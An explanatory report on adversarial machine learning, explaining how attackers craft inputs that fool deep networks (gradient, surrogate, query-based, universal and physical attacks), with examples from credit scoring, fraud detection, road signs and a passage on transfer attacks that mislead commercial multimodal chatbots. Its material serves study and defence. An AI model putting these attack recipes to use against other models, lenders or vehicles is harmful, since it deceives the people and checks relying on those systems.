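# Brittleness of deep learning models under adversarial attack, in finance and automated driving

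## What do brittleness, black box and adversarial example mean?

Deep neural networks are computer models that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers use them to recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech, score loan applications and help steer cars. These models often do very well on ordinary test data but can fail on inputs that are almost identical to it. This tendency is called *brittleness*, and an attacker can exploit it by searching for inputs that make the model fail.

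Brittleness matters most when someone gains from a model's failure. A borrower may want a loan that a bank's model would refuse, and a vandal may want a car to misread a sign. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that cause such failures and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

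### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input, given as a row of numbers, and picks one label from a fixed list. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a row of 3,072 numbers. A loan application might be a row of twenty, for income, age, amount requested and so on. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write an image classifier as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$, which takes $m$ numbers and returns one of $k$ labels.

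A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one score $z_c$ for each label $c$, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

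$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the label with the largest $p$. People often read this value as the model's confidence, but the formula does not guarantee that answers with $p = 0.99$ are right 99% of the time.

The weights are the model's *parameters*, usually written $\theta$. One network that Szegedy and colleagues studied in 2013 already had about a billion. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the model is on a given example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write the loss as $J(\theta, x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3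 when it is 0.1.

The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training computes the slopes for the parameters, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes these slopes, can also compute them for the input while the parameters stay fixed. The input slopes show which pixels to brighten or darken to raise the loss fastest, and most attacks start from them.

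### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would see no relevant change. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, took photographs that the image network AlexNet had labelled correctly and found tiny changes that made it label a series of them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and the altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

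Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes, because the direction of a change matters more than its size. When the same team covered images of handwritten digits with noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were made for.

The word "relevant" matters in the definition because researchers disagree about whether the change in an adversarial example has to be invisible. Szegedy and colleagues meant imperceptible changes. Others have used visible patches and, on road signs, black and white stickers. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues require only that a modified input make a deployed model misbehave. A sticker on a stop sign is visible, but a human driver still sees a stop sign, so it falls within the definition here.

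For images, most researchers settle the matter with a limit on size. Let $x$ be an input with correct label $c^*$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the attacker adds. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual condition. The attack succeeds if

$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon .$$

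In words, the predicted class is no longer the correct one, and the size of the perturbation is at most ε. The meaning of ε, the *perturbation budget*, depends on how size is measured. Under the $L_\infty$ measure, size is the largest change to any single number in the input, so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. Under the $L_2$ measure, size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

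A common budget for small colour photographs is $L_\infty$ with ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value move by at most eight steps. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a larger network's answer with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that such a file can record. For handwritten digits they used a much larger budget, 0.25, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people read the altered versions easily.

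*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when someone attacks it within a given budget. Strictly, an input counts only if no permitted change would fool the model. Testing every change is impossible, because a single photograph with 3,072 colour values and 17 permitted settings for each has up to about $10^{3780}$ variants. Researchers instead run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack might fool the model on some of those inputs. One standard network in their study classified 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

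Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, and many people still think of adversarial examples that way. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call this a misconception where security is at stake. A real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works and will make as large a change as the situation allows. They recommend plotting accuracy against the attacker's budget, meaning the largest change allowed, because a model that is more accurate without an attack can be less accurate at higher budgets.

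### The same idea on a loan form

Banks mostly work with *tabular data*, records made of named fields such as income or transaction amount. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) describes a customer whose loan application a model is about to reject and who enters false information to change the result. The application still has to look credible to a loan officer, who will probably check the income but probably not the number of pets. If the model gives some weight to the number of pets, the customer can falsify that field with less risk of being caught.

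Counting every field equally would miss this. Ballet and colleagues therefore multiply the change in each field by a weight $v_j$ for how closely an expert would look at that field, and measure the size of the result, $\|\delta \odot v\|_p$, where $\odot$ means multiplication field by field. Their attack based on this measure made larger changes overall than DeepFool, a standard image attack, but put them in fields with low weights. It changed the model's decision in almost 95% of cases on three of their four credit datasets and in 86% on the fourth. The team involved no loan officers and used the statistical correlation between each field and the outcome as a stand-in for expert attention, so whether real experts would have overlooked the changes is an open question.

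In their comparison, the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect, also varied widely between attacks. DeepFool succeeded about 100% of the time, while a quick one-step method from the image literature succeeded between 0% and 59%, depending on the dataset. A bank that had tried only the quick method might have thought some of these models were safe.

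An altered financial record also has to be one that could exist. Slightly changing a photograph's pixels still leaves a valid photograph, whereas changing a financial record can produce an error, such as a negative age. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, therefore excludes changes that break the rules of the data, such as altering a field that cannot change or making two related fields contradict each other. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets its simulated attackers change only the fields that an applicant controls.

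The correct answer is also harder to check for a loan application than for a photograph. A person can see that an altered picture still shows a dog, but can't tell from a loan form whether the borrower will repay.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People use "black box" with two unrelated meanings, sometimes in the same paper. Niewzwaag and colleagues, for example, describe large combined models as having a "black-box nature" because auditors struggle to examine them, and a few paragraphs later use "black-box" for an attacker who has no access to the model. Using a separate term for each meaning avoids the confusion.

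An *opaque model* is one whose workings do not show why it produced an output. Its owner can inspect every parameter and still not know why it rejected an applicant. Szegedy and colleagues meant this when they wrote that deep networks learn "uninterpretable solutions".

In a *black-box attack*, the attacker cannot see inside the model and has at most its outputs. The opposite is a *white-box attack*, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. The attacker might know the type of model, for example, but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its makers trained it on pictures of animals. That is often enough to build a *surrogate model*, which the attacker can inspect and use in place of the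 hidden target to design the attack. If the resulting adversarial example also works against the target, researchers call this *transfer*.

How hard a model is to interpret is separate from how much access outsiders have to it. A deep network with published parameters is opaque but open to white-box attack. A bank's simple scorecard may be readable to the bank while outsiders see only "approved" or "declined". A readable model can also be brittle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights that anyone can inspect, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones.

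### Poisoning and distribution shift

Attackers use adversarial examples against a model in deployment, after training has set its parameters. They change the model's input and leave the model itself unchanged, which security researchers call *evasion*. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker corrupts the training, for example by adding doctored images to the training data so that the model misreads any stop sign that carries a certain mark. Poisoning requires different access and different defences, and is outside the scope of this report.

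*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, a car trained in sunshine drives into snow, or a credit model fitted in good years meets a recession. A brittle model may fail under either distribution shift or attack, but the failures arise differently. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues made this distinction early, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They noted that methods for tracking drifting data allow the data to change over time, but do not allow that change to depend on the classifier. Fraud does depend on it, because fraudsters study the bank and adapt again after each repair.

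### How researchers found the problem

Spammers were evading email filters before researchers had a theory of such attacks. Early filters added up evidence word by word, and Dalvi and colleagues described how spammers beat them by inserting words typical of legitimate mail and breaking up telltale words with punctuation. They modeled the contest as a game in which each edit has some disadvantage for the spammer. The spammer edits a message only if the gain from getting it through outweighs the combined disadvantages, and will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Their analysis assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it.

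These filters were linear, meaning they summed weighted evidence, and for some years researchers hoped nonlinear models would resist attacks better. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 experiment in which the most aggressive attack its designers could think of got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. The result was misleading because the attack suited linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the nonlinear model and easily evaded such detectors.

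Szegedy and colleagues arrived at the same technique that year while studying what image networks had learned, rather than security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the label a network gave it. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected to need to alter the background or the shape of the object, and were surprised to find that changes people could barely see were enough. They also found that an example made for one network often misled another, even one trained on different images. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search to a single step that took little computation, and proposed an explanation for why it works.

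Many accounts date the field from these image papers, but Biggio and Roli object, tracing it to the spam work of 2004. Both groups of researchers initially hoped for a fix, but the problem remains. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, under mild assumptions, even image networks with random, untrained parameters have this weakness. A month later, Salvatore and colleagues judged that networks were still far less robust than human vision.

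### Where learned models sit in a car and in a bank

An automated vehicle passes information along a chain. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings. Recognition models, usually neural networks, find the cars, pedestrians, lane markings and signs. Prediction models estimate where each road user will be in the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and control software turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some developers train one large network to do several of these jobs at once. An attacker on the roadside can usually reach only the start of the chain, and a mistake there does not always change how the vehicle drives. The recogniser may misread a sign in one camera frame and get it right in the next, or a stored map may supply the correct speed limit. Results are therefore described as *component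 level* if they concern one model alone and *system level* if they concern the whole vehicle or financial process that contains it. Vassilev and colleagues list misread stop signs together with cars that swerved into oncoming lanes, although only the swerving is a system-level result.

In a financial firm the models are more scattered. A credit model uses an application and a credit history to estimate how likely the borrower is to repay, and the lender compares the estimate with a threshold. Niewzwaag and colleagues study online lending between private individuals, where much of the input is what applicants write about themselves. Fraud models score transactions as they happen, and the firm blocks suspicious ones or sends them to an analyst. Dalvi and colleagues list fraud detection among the fields where culprits learn to avoid whatever gave them away before. Trading models use streams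 of market data and news to forecast prices or choose orders. An outsider cannot normally edit those streams, but can place orders or publish text that becomes part of them. Identity checks, document checks, human reviewers and limits on losses surround all of these models, so fooling a credit model is a component-level result until the lender pays out the loan.

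## How does an attacker find an input that fools a model?

An attacker searches for an adversarial example by looking for the change $\delta$ that raises the model's loss as much as possible without exceeding the budget ε. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. The standard approximations use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attacker who lacks the parameters has to take a gradient from another model, estimate one from the target model's outputs, or search without a gradient.

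### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Let $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient, with one slope $g_i$ for each number in the input. If the change is small, the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, each $\delta_i$ can take any value between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore choose them one at a time. The product $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ uses the whole allowance and has the same sign as $g_i$. Making that choice for every input number gives

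$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It needs only one pass of backpropagation. The formula leaves out the sizes of the slopes because changing a less sensitive pixel by less would not let the attacker change another pixel by more.

The formula gives an *untargeted* attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker picks a specific wrong label and changes the input to lower the loss for that label.

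A linear model shows how much the number of inputs matters. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, as many as a 32 by 32 colour photograph has, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, moves each input in whichever direction lowers the score. One input contributes only about 0.0003, but all the contributions add up:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

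With 10 inputs, the same attack shifts the score by about 0.003. If the score is the log-odds in a logistic regression, the attack on 3,072 inputs lowers a probability of 60% to about 36%, while the attack on 10 inputs lowers it to 59.9%. In general, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the larger model's score by about 0.017.

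Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far this arithmetic explains their failures, but the one-step method still works on them. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a multilayer network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

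A deep network's slopes change as the input moves, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so before the attacker has used up the budget. The remedy is to take a smaller step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, credits an early version to Kurakin and colleagues. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

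$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ takes any input number that has moved more than ε from its original value and returns it to the nearest permitted value. The name is *projected gradient descent*, although the attacker is pushing the loss up, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

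The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues attacked an image classifier that they had hardened by *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. The classifier labelled 87.3% of ordinary photographs correctly. With a budget of 8/255, a one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, a seven-step attack to 50.0% and a twenty-step attack to 45.8%. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

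A search that climbs step by step can also get stuck on a minor peak in the loss. To test how serious this was, Mądry and colleagues started searches from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places but at very similar levels of loss, so the team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence comes from experiments on the networks they tried, and the conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients.

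### Borrowing the gradient from a surrogate

Most companies do not publish the parameters of their models. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker who sees only the final labels can still use gradient methods, by training a surrogate. The attacker collects a few images of the right kind, has the target model label them and trains a network on those labels. This first surrogate is poor, so the attacker moves each image a little in the direction to which the surrogate's output is most sensitive, has the target label the new images and trains again. Each round doubles the collection and concentrates the queries where the labels are likely to change. The attacker then runs the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate and sends the resulting images to the target.

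The main target was a digit classifier that an online service, MetaMind, trained automatically and hosted. Papernot and colleagues supplied the training images but could not see the model. In one trial, they built a surrogate model from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, doubling the set six times to reach 6,400 queries. The hosted model misclassified 78.72% of the resulting adversarial examples. The better-known figure of 84.24% comes from another surrogate, which started from 150 images in a standard test set. Both results used ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the budget in the worked example. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively. The team had set up all of these models in its own accounts, so the experiments showed that the method works on hidden models but did not defeat any product in use.

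A surrogate need not be accurate, but its boundaries between labels should run in similar places to the target model's. The surrogate built from trackpad digits recognised only 67% of ordinary test digits.

Attackers today can often avoid querying the target model while building an attack, because good surrogates are free to download. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, attacked multimodal large language models, the kind used in chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. As surrogates, they used three public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They altered each picture so that CLIP's internal representation of it resembled that of a different picture, and sent nothing to the commercial models until the final test. Given one altered picture, six of those models described a market scene that was not in it.

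With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Halving the budget to 8/255 cut the average on six of the ten from 81.4% to 47.7%. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the target's description of the altered picture sufficiently similar to its description of the intended one. This goal is stricter than Papernot's, where any wrong digit counted. Letting the target reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with reasoning set to high.

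A few queries can improve transfer further. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, covered parts of a picture, recorded how a model's description changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the parts that affected the description most. Against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, their best success rate was 97% when they probed the target itself and 93% when they probed an open model. Newer models are sometimes harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack that altered both a picture and its caption succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% on two small GPT-5 models.

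Attacks that fool ordinary models can fail against hardened ones. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on image classifiers with a perturbation budget of 4/255. One of the strongest transfer attacks had a success rate of 87.39% on an ordinary model but only 2.17% on a model with a defence from 2020. They argue that the literature overstates how well black-box attacks work because it tests them mostly on undefended models. However, using hardened models as surrogates raised success against hardened targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points.

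An attack transfers better the more closely the surrogate model resembles its target, as *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, seven-step attacks made on an ordinarily trained copy of their network barely affected the hardened network, which still got 86.0% of photographs right. Attacks made on a second hardened copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, and attacks that used the network's own gradient reduced it to 50.0%. An attacker usually cannot measure the resemblance beforehand, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed.

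### Using the target's scores

Some services return a score for every label as well as the top answer, which lets an attacker estimate the gradient directly. The attacker raises one input number slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the results:

$$g_i \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $f$ is a loss computed from the scores, $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ stands for a change to input $i$ alone. No surrogate is necessary, but each slope takes two queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, worked out the price for a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. It has 268,203 input numbers, so a single full gradient takes 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds per query that is about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore updated small batches of pixels at a time and began with the ones that mattered most.

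Later attacks did without the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) recoloured a randomly placed square of the image within the budget and kept the change only if the scores moved towards a wrong label. The squares shrank as the search went on. With ε = 0.05, successful attacks on three ordinary image networks took 31, 73 and 197 queries on average. The median on one network was a single query, because the attack's initial striped pattern was usually enough. At most 0.3% of attempts failed, meaning that they had not succeeded within 10,000 queries, a limit that was still common practice in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026).

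This kind of search also works on models whose gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a digit classifier that Mądry's group had hardened against $L_\infty$ changes and attacked it with $L_2$ changes of up to 2.5. Projected gradient descent with 100 restarts cut its accuracy to 36.0%, and the Square Attack cut it to 2.4%.

### Searching with only the final label

If the target returns only a label, most small changes to the input leave that label unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell whether they helped. The attacker therefore starts with an image that the target already labels wrongly, perhaps a completely different picture, and makes it more like the original while keeping the wrong label.

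*PopSkipJump* (2021) describes the three steps of a well-known version, HopSkipJump. First, the attacker searches along the line between the two images for the point where the label changes, halving the interval each time, so that ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the distance. Second, the attacker tries many small random changes around that point. The average of the changes that keep the wrong label shows which way the boundary faces. Third, the attacker moves the image in that direction and repeats the steps, getting closer to the original each time.

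The search takes many queries, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) treats their number as a direct measure of how serious the threat is. Probes around a decision boundary also fall on both sides of it, and *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) found that the target flagged roughly half of HopSkipJump's queries as bad. On a system that monitors for abuse, thousands of flagged queries could get the attacker's account closed long before the search finished.

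### One perturbation for many inputs

The methods so far produce a new perturbation for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that changes the label of most images. It has to stay within the budget and satisfy

$$\Pr_{x}\big[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big] \geq r,$$

where $r$ is the share of images that the attacker wants to affect. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever an image with the pattern added still gets its original label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to the pattern and trims the result to fit the budget.

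The team built patterns from 10,000 images for six networks, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of images not used in the search. On one network, a pattern built from only 500 images changed the labels of over 30% of new ones. The patterns also worked on other networks, though less well. One made for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a similar perturbation for CLIP, meant to work across images, models and tasks.

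An attacker using a universal pattern doesn't need to know the input beforehand. The attacker does the heavy computation once and can then add the pattern to new images without further work or access to the model.

### Optimising over many viewing conditions

An attacker who alters a physical object does not control the pixels that reach the model, because they also depend on the camera's distance and angle, the lighting and noise. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reported that many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. Those photographs were taken nearly straight on, and ordinary adversarial examples tend to fail when the viewpoint changes. According to the 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples*, examples made in one step are more likely to still fool a model after being photographed than examples refined over many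 optimisation steps.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the viewing conditions into the search. Let $t$ be one possible transformation, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, drawn from a range $T$ of conditions that the attacker expects. The attacker then looks for

$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log p(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\big].$$

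The first term is the average log-probability of the wrong label over all those conditions. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the object for looking different from the original. At each step the attacker draws a random batch of conditions, averages their gradients and adjusts the object's colours. Athalye and colleagues call this *expectation over transformation*.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a shell pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. A baseball designed to be labeled an espresso was labeled as one in 59%. A pattern that must work from more angles and distances generally has to be more visible. Athalye and colleagues also had full access to the classifier, so they did not need an attack that would transfer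 from another model.

### What each route requires

| Route | Knowledge of the target | Queries to the target | Control over the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent | Structure and parameters | None | Exact value of every number |
| Surrogate trained on the target's labels | Kind of input and list of labels | Thousands to train it (6,400 in one trial by Papernot and colleagues), then none | Exact value of every number |
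| Public surrogate | The task, and a public model that resembles the target | None, or a few to guide the attack | Exact value of every number |
| Output scores | None beyond the scores | From a handful to 10,000 per input | Exact value of every number |
| Final label only | None beyond the label | Many per input, about half of them flagged | Exact values, and a starting input that the target already gets wrong |
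| Universal perturbation | Parameters or a surrogate, and sample inputs | None | Ability to add one pattern to every input |
| Many viewing conditions | Parameters or a surrogate, and the likely conditions | None | The object's surface only |

Experiments take the attacker's control over the input for granted more often than any other requirement. A loan applicant can change only a few fields and may get only one decision per application, which rules out most searches that rely on repeated queries. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot see the outputs of the models in passing cars, so they need a surrogate model to design the pattern. The pattern must also work from many distances, and it may still fail to transfer to a commercial vehicle. None of these experiments measured how often criminals attempt such attacks.

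## Why can changes too small to notice fool a deep network?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, but a March 2026 review by Salvatore and colleagues found no consensus. Thériault also calls the theory behind adversarial attacks "still unclear" in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, a doctoral thesis from the 2024/2025 academic year.

Any explanation has to account for why the direction of a change matters more than its size, why adversarial examples transfer between networks, and why attacks with many steps work better than single-step attacks.

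The evidence is also of two kinds, causal and correlational. In a causal test, researchers change the supposed cause and see whether robustness changes. For correlational evidence, they check whether the supposed cause and the weakness occur together in existing networks, which leaves open whether one produces the other.

### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary linear behaviour is enough for tiny changes to fool a network when the input has thousands of numbers, because the changes can all push a score the same way. Deep networks are nonlinear as a whole, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data.

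If this explanation is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, not just scattered pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by changing an image of a handwritten digit by increasing amounts, ε, in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The network's scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of values. An attacker therefore needs only a roughly correct direction. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if networks trained on the same task learn similar weights.

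To check the link between linearity and transfer, the team took digits that fooled a deep network and tested them on two simpler models. When a one-layer linear classifier also made a mistake, it gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points and is much less linear, matched the deep network's wrong label in 54.3% of its own mistakes. Its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. These results fit the linear account, but the models differ in more than linearity, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

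The main objection to the linearity account is that it explains too little about deep networks. On a truly linear model, one step in the right direction is the best attack. Salvatore and colleagues therefore argue that the success of many-step attacks points to nonlinearity. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

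The arithmetic is also incomplete, because extra pixels let the attacker shift the score further but may also raise the score that an ordinary image produces. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on the direction of the weights as well as their number. If the weights line up well with the real difference between two classes, the shift and the ordinary score grow together, and the attacker gains nothing from the extra pixels.

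### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples on some classes of images, so linearity alone is not enough to cause them. They attributed adversarial examples to the angle of the *decision boundary*, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the model's label changes.

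Real photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. Most ways of changing a photograph's pixels produce something that no camera would record. Training forces the network's decision boundary to separate the classes within the thin part, but barely constrains the boundary's angle elsewhere. A tilted boundary can separate every training example correctly and still pass very close to all of them.

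Suppose a classifier uses two numbers to tell cats from dogs. The first, $a$, is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second, $b$, is noise between −0.01 and 0.01 that is unrelated to the class. The rules "cat if $a > 0$" and "cat if $a + 50b > 0$" both label every animal correctly. An attacker has to change $a$ by 1 to fool the first rule, but can always fool the second by changing $b$ by about 0.03. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish the rules, because $b$ stays within its narrow range unless someone alters it.

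Tanay and Griffin connected the tilt to *regularisation*, a penalty during training that discourages large weights. With a very strong penalty, their classifier came close to a rule that assigns each input to the class whose average is nearest, and adversarial examples were weakest. With a very weak penalty, the classifier overfitted by tilting its boundary, and strong adversarial examples appeared. The link is more tentative for deep networks, where *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) only conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

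Overfitting probably doesn't cause most of the tilt, because standard remedies for it don't help deep networks much. Goodfellow and colleagues found no significant benefit from several common ones. They also combined twelve networks trained from different random starts, which should cancel out each network's individual quirks, but attacks designed against the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of digits. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain why attacks transfer between networks, since independent networks have no obvious reason to overfit in the same direction.

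### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that small, fragile patterns in images often carry real information about the class. A network trained only for accuracy will use whatever predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

A small change to the two-number example shows this. Let $a$ average 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Let $b$ average 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Although $b$ is tiny, it is the better guide. A rule based on $a$ alone is right 84% of the time, while the best rule using both numbers gives $b$ 200 times the weight of $a$ and is right 98.7% of the time. Now let an attacker change each number by up to 0.04. The accuracy of the first rule falls only to 83%, but that of the second falls to 9%. This failure is not due to overfitting, and more data would not fix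 it.

In the formal version, a *feature* is any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

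Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $\inf$ means the worst case over that set. A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then altered each training photograph slightly so that the network gave it a chosen wrong label. The $L_2$ norm of each change was at most 0.5, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced each photograph's true label with the wrong one. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

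A network trained on perturbed images with randomly chosen wrong labels classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a given class had the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the dogs visible in the images would mislabel every dog in the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

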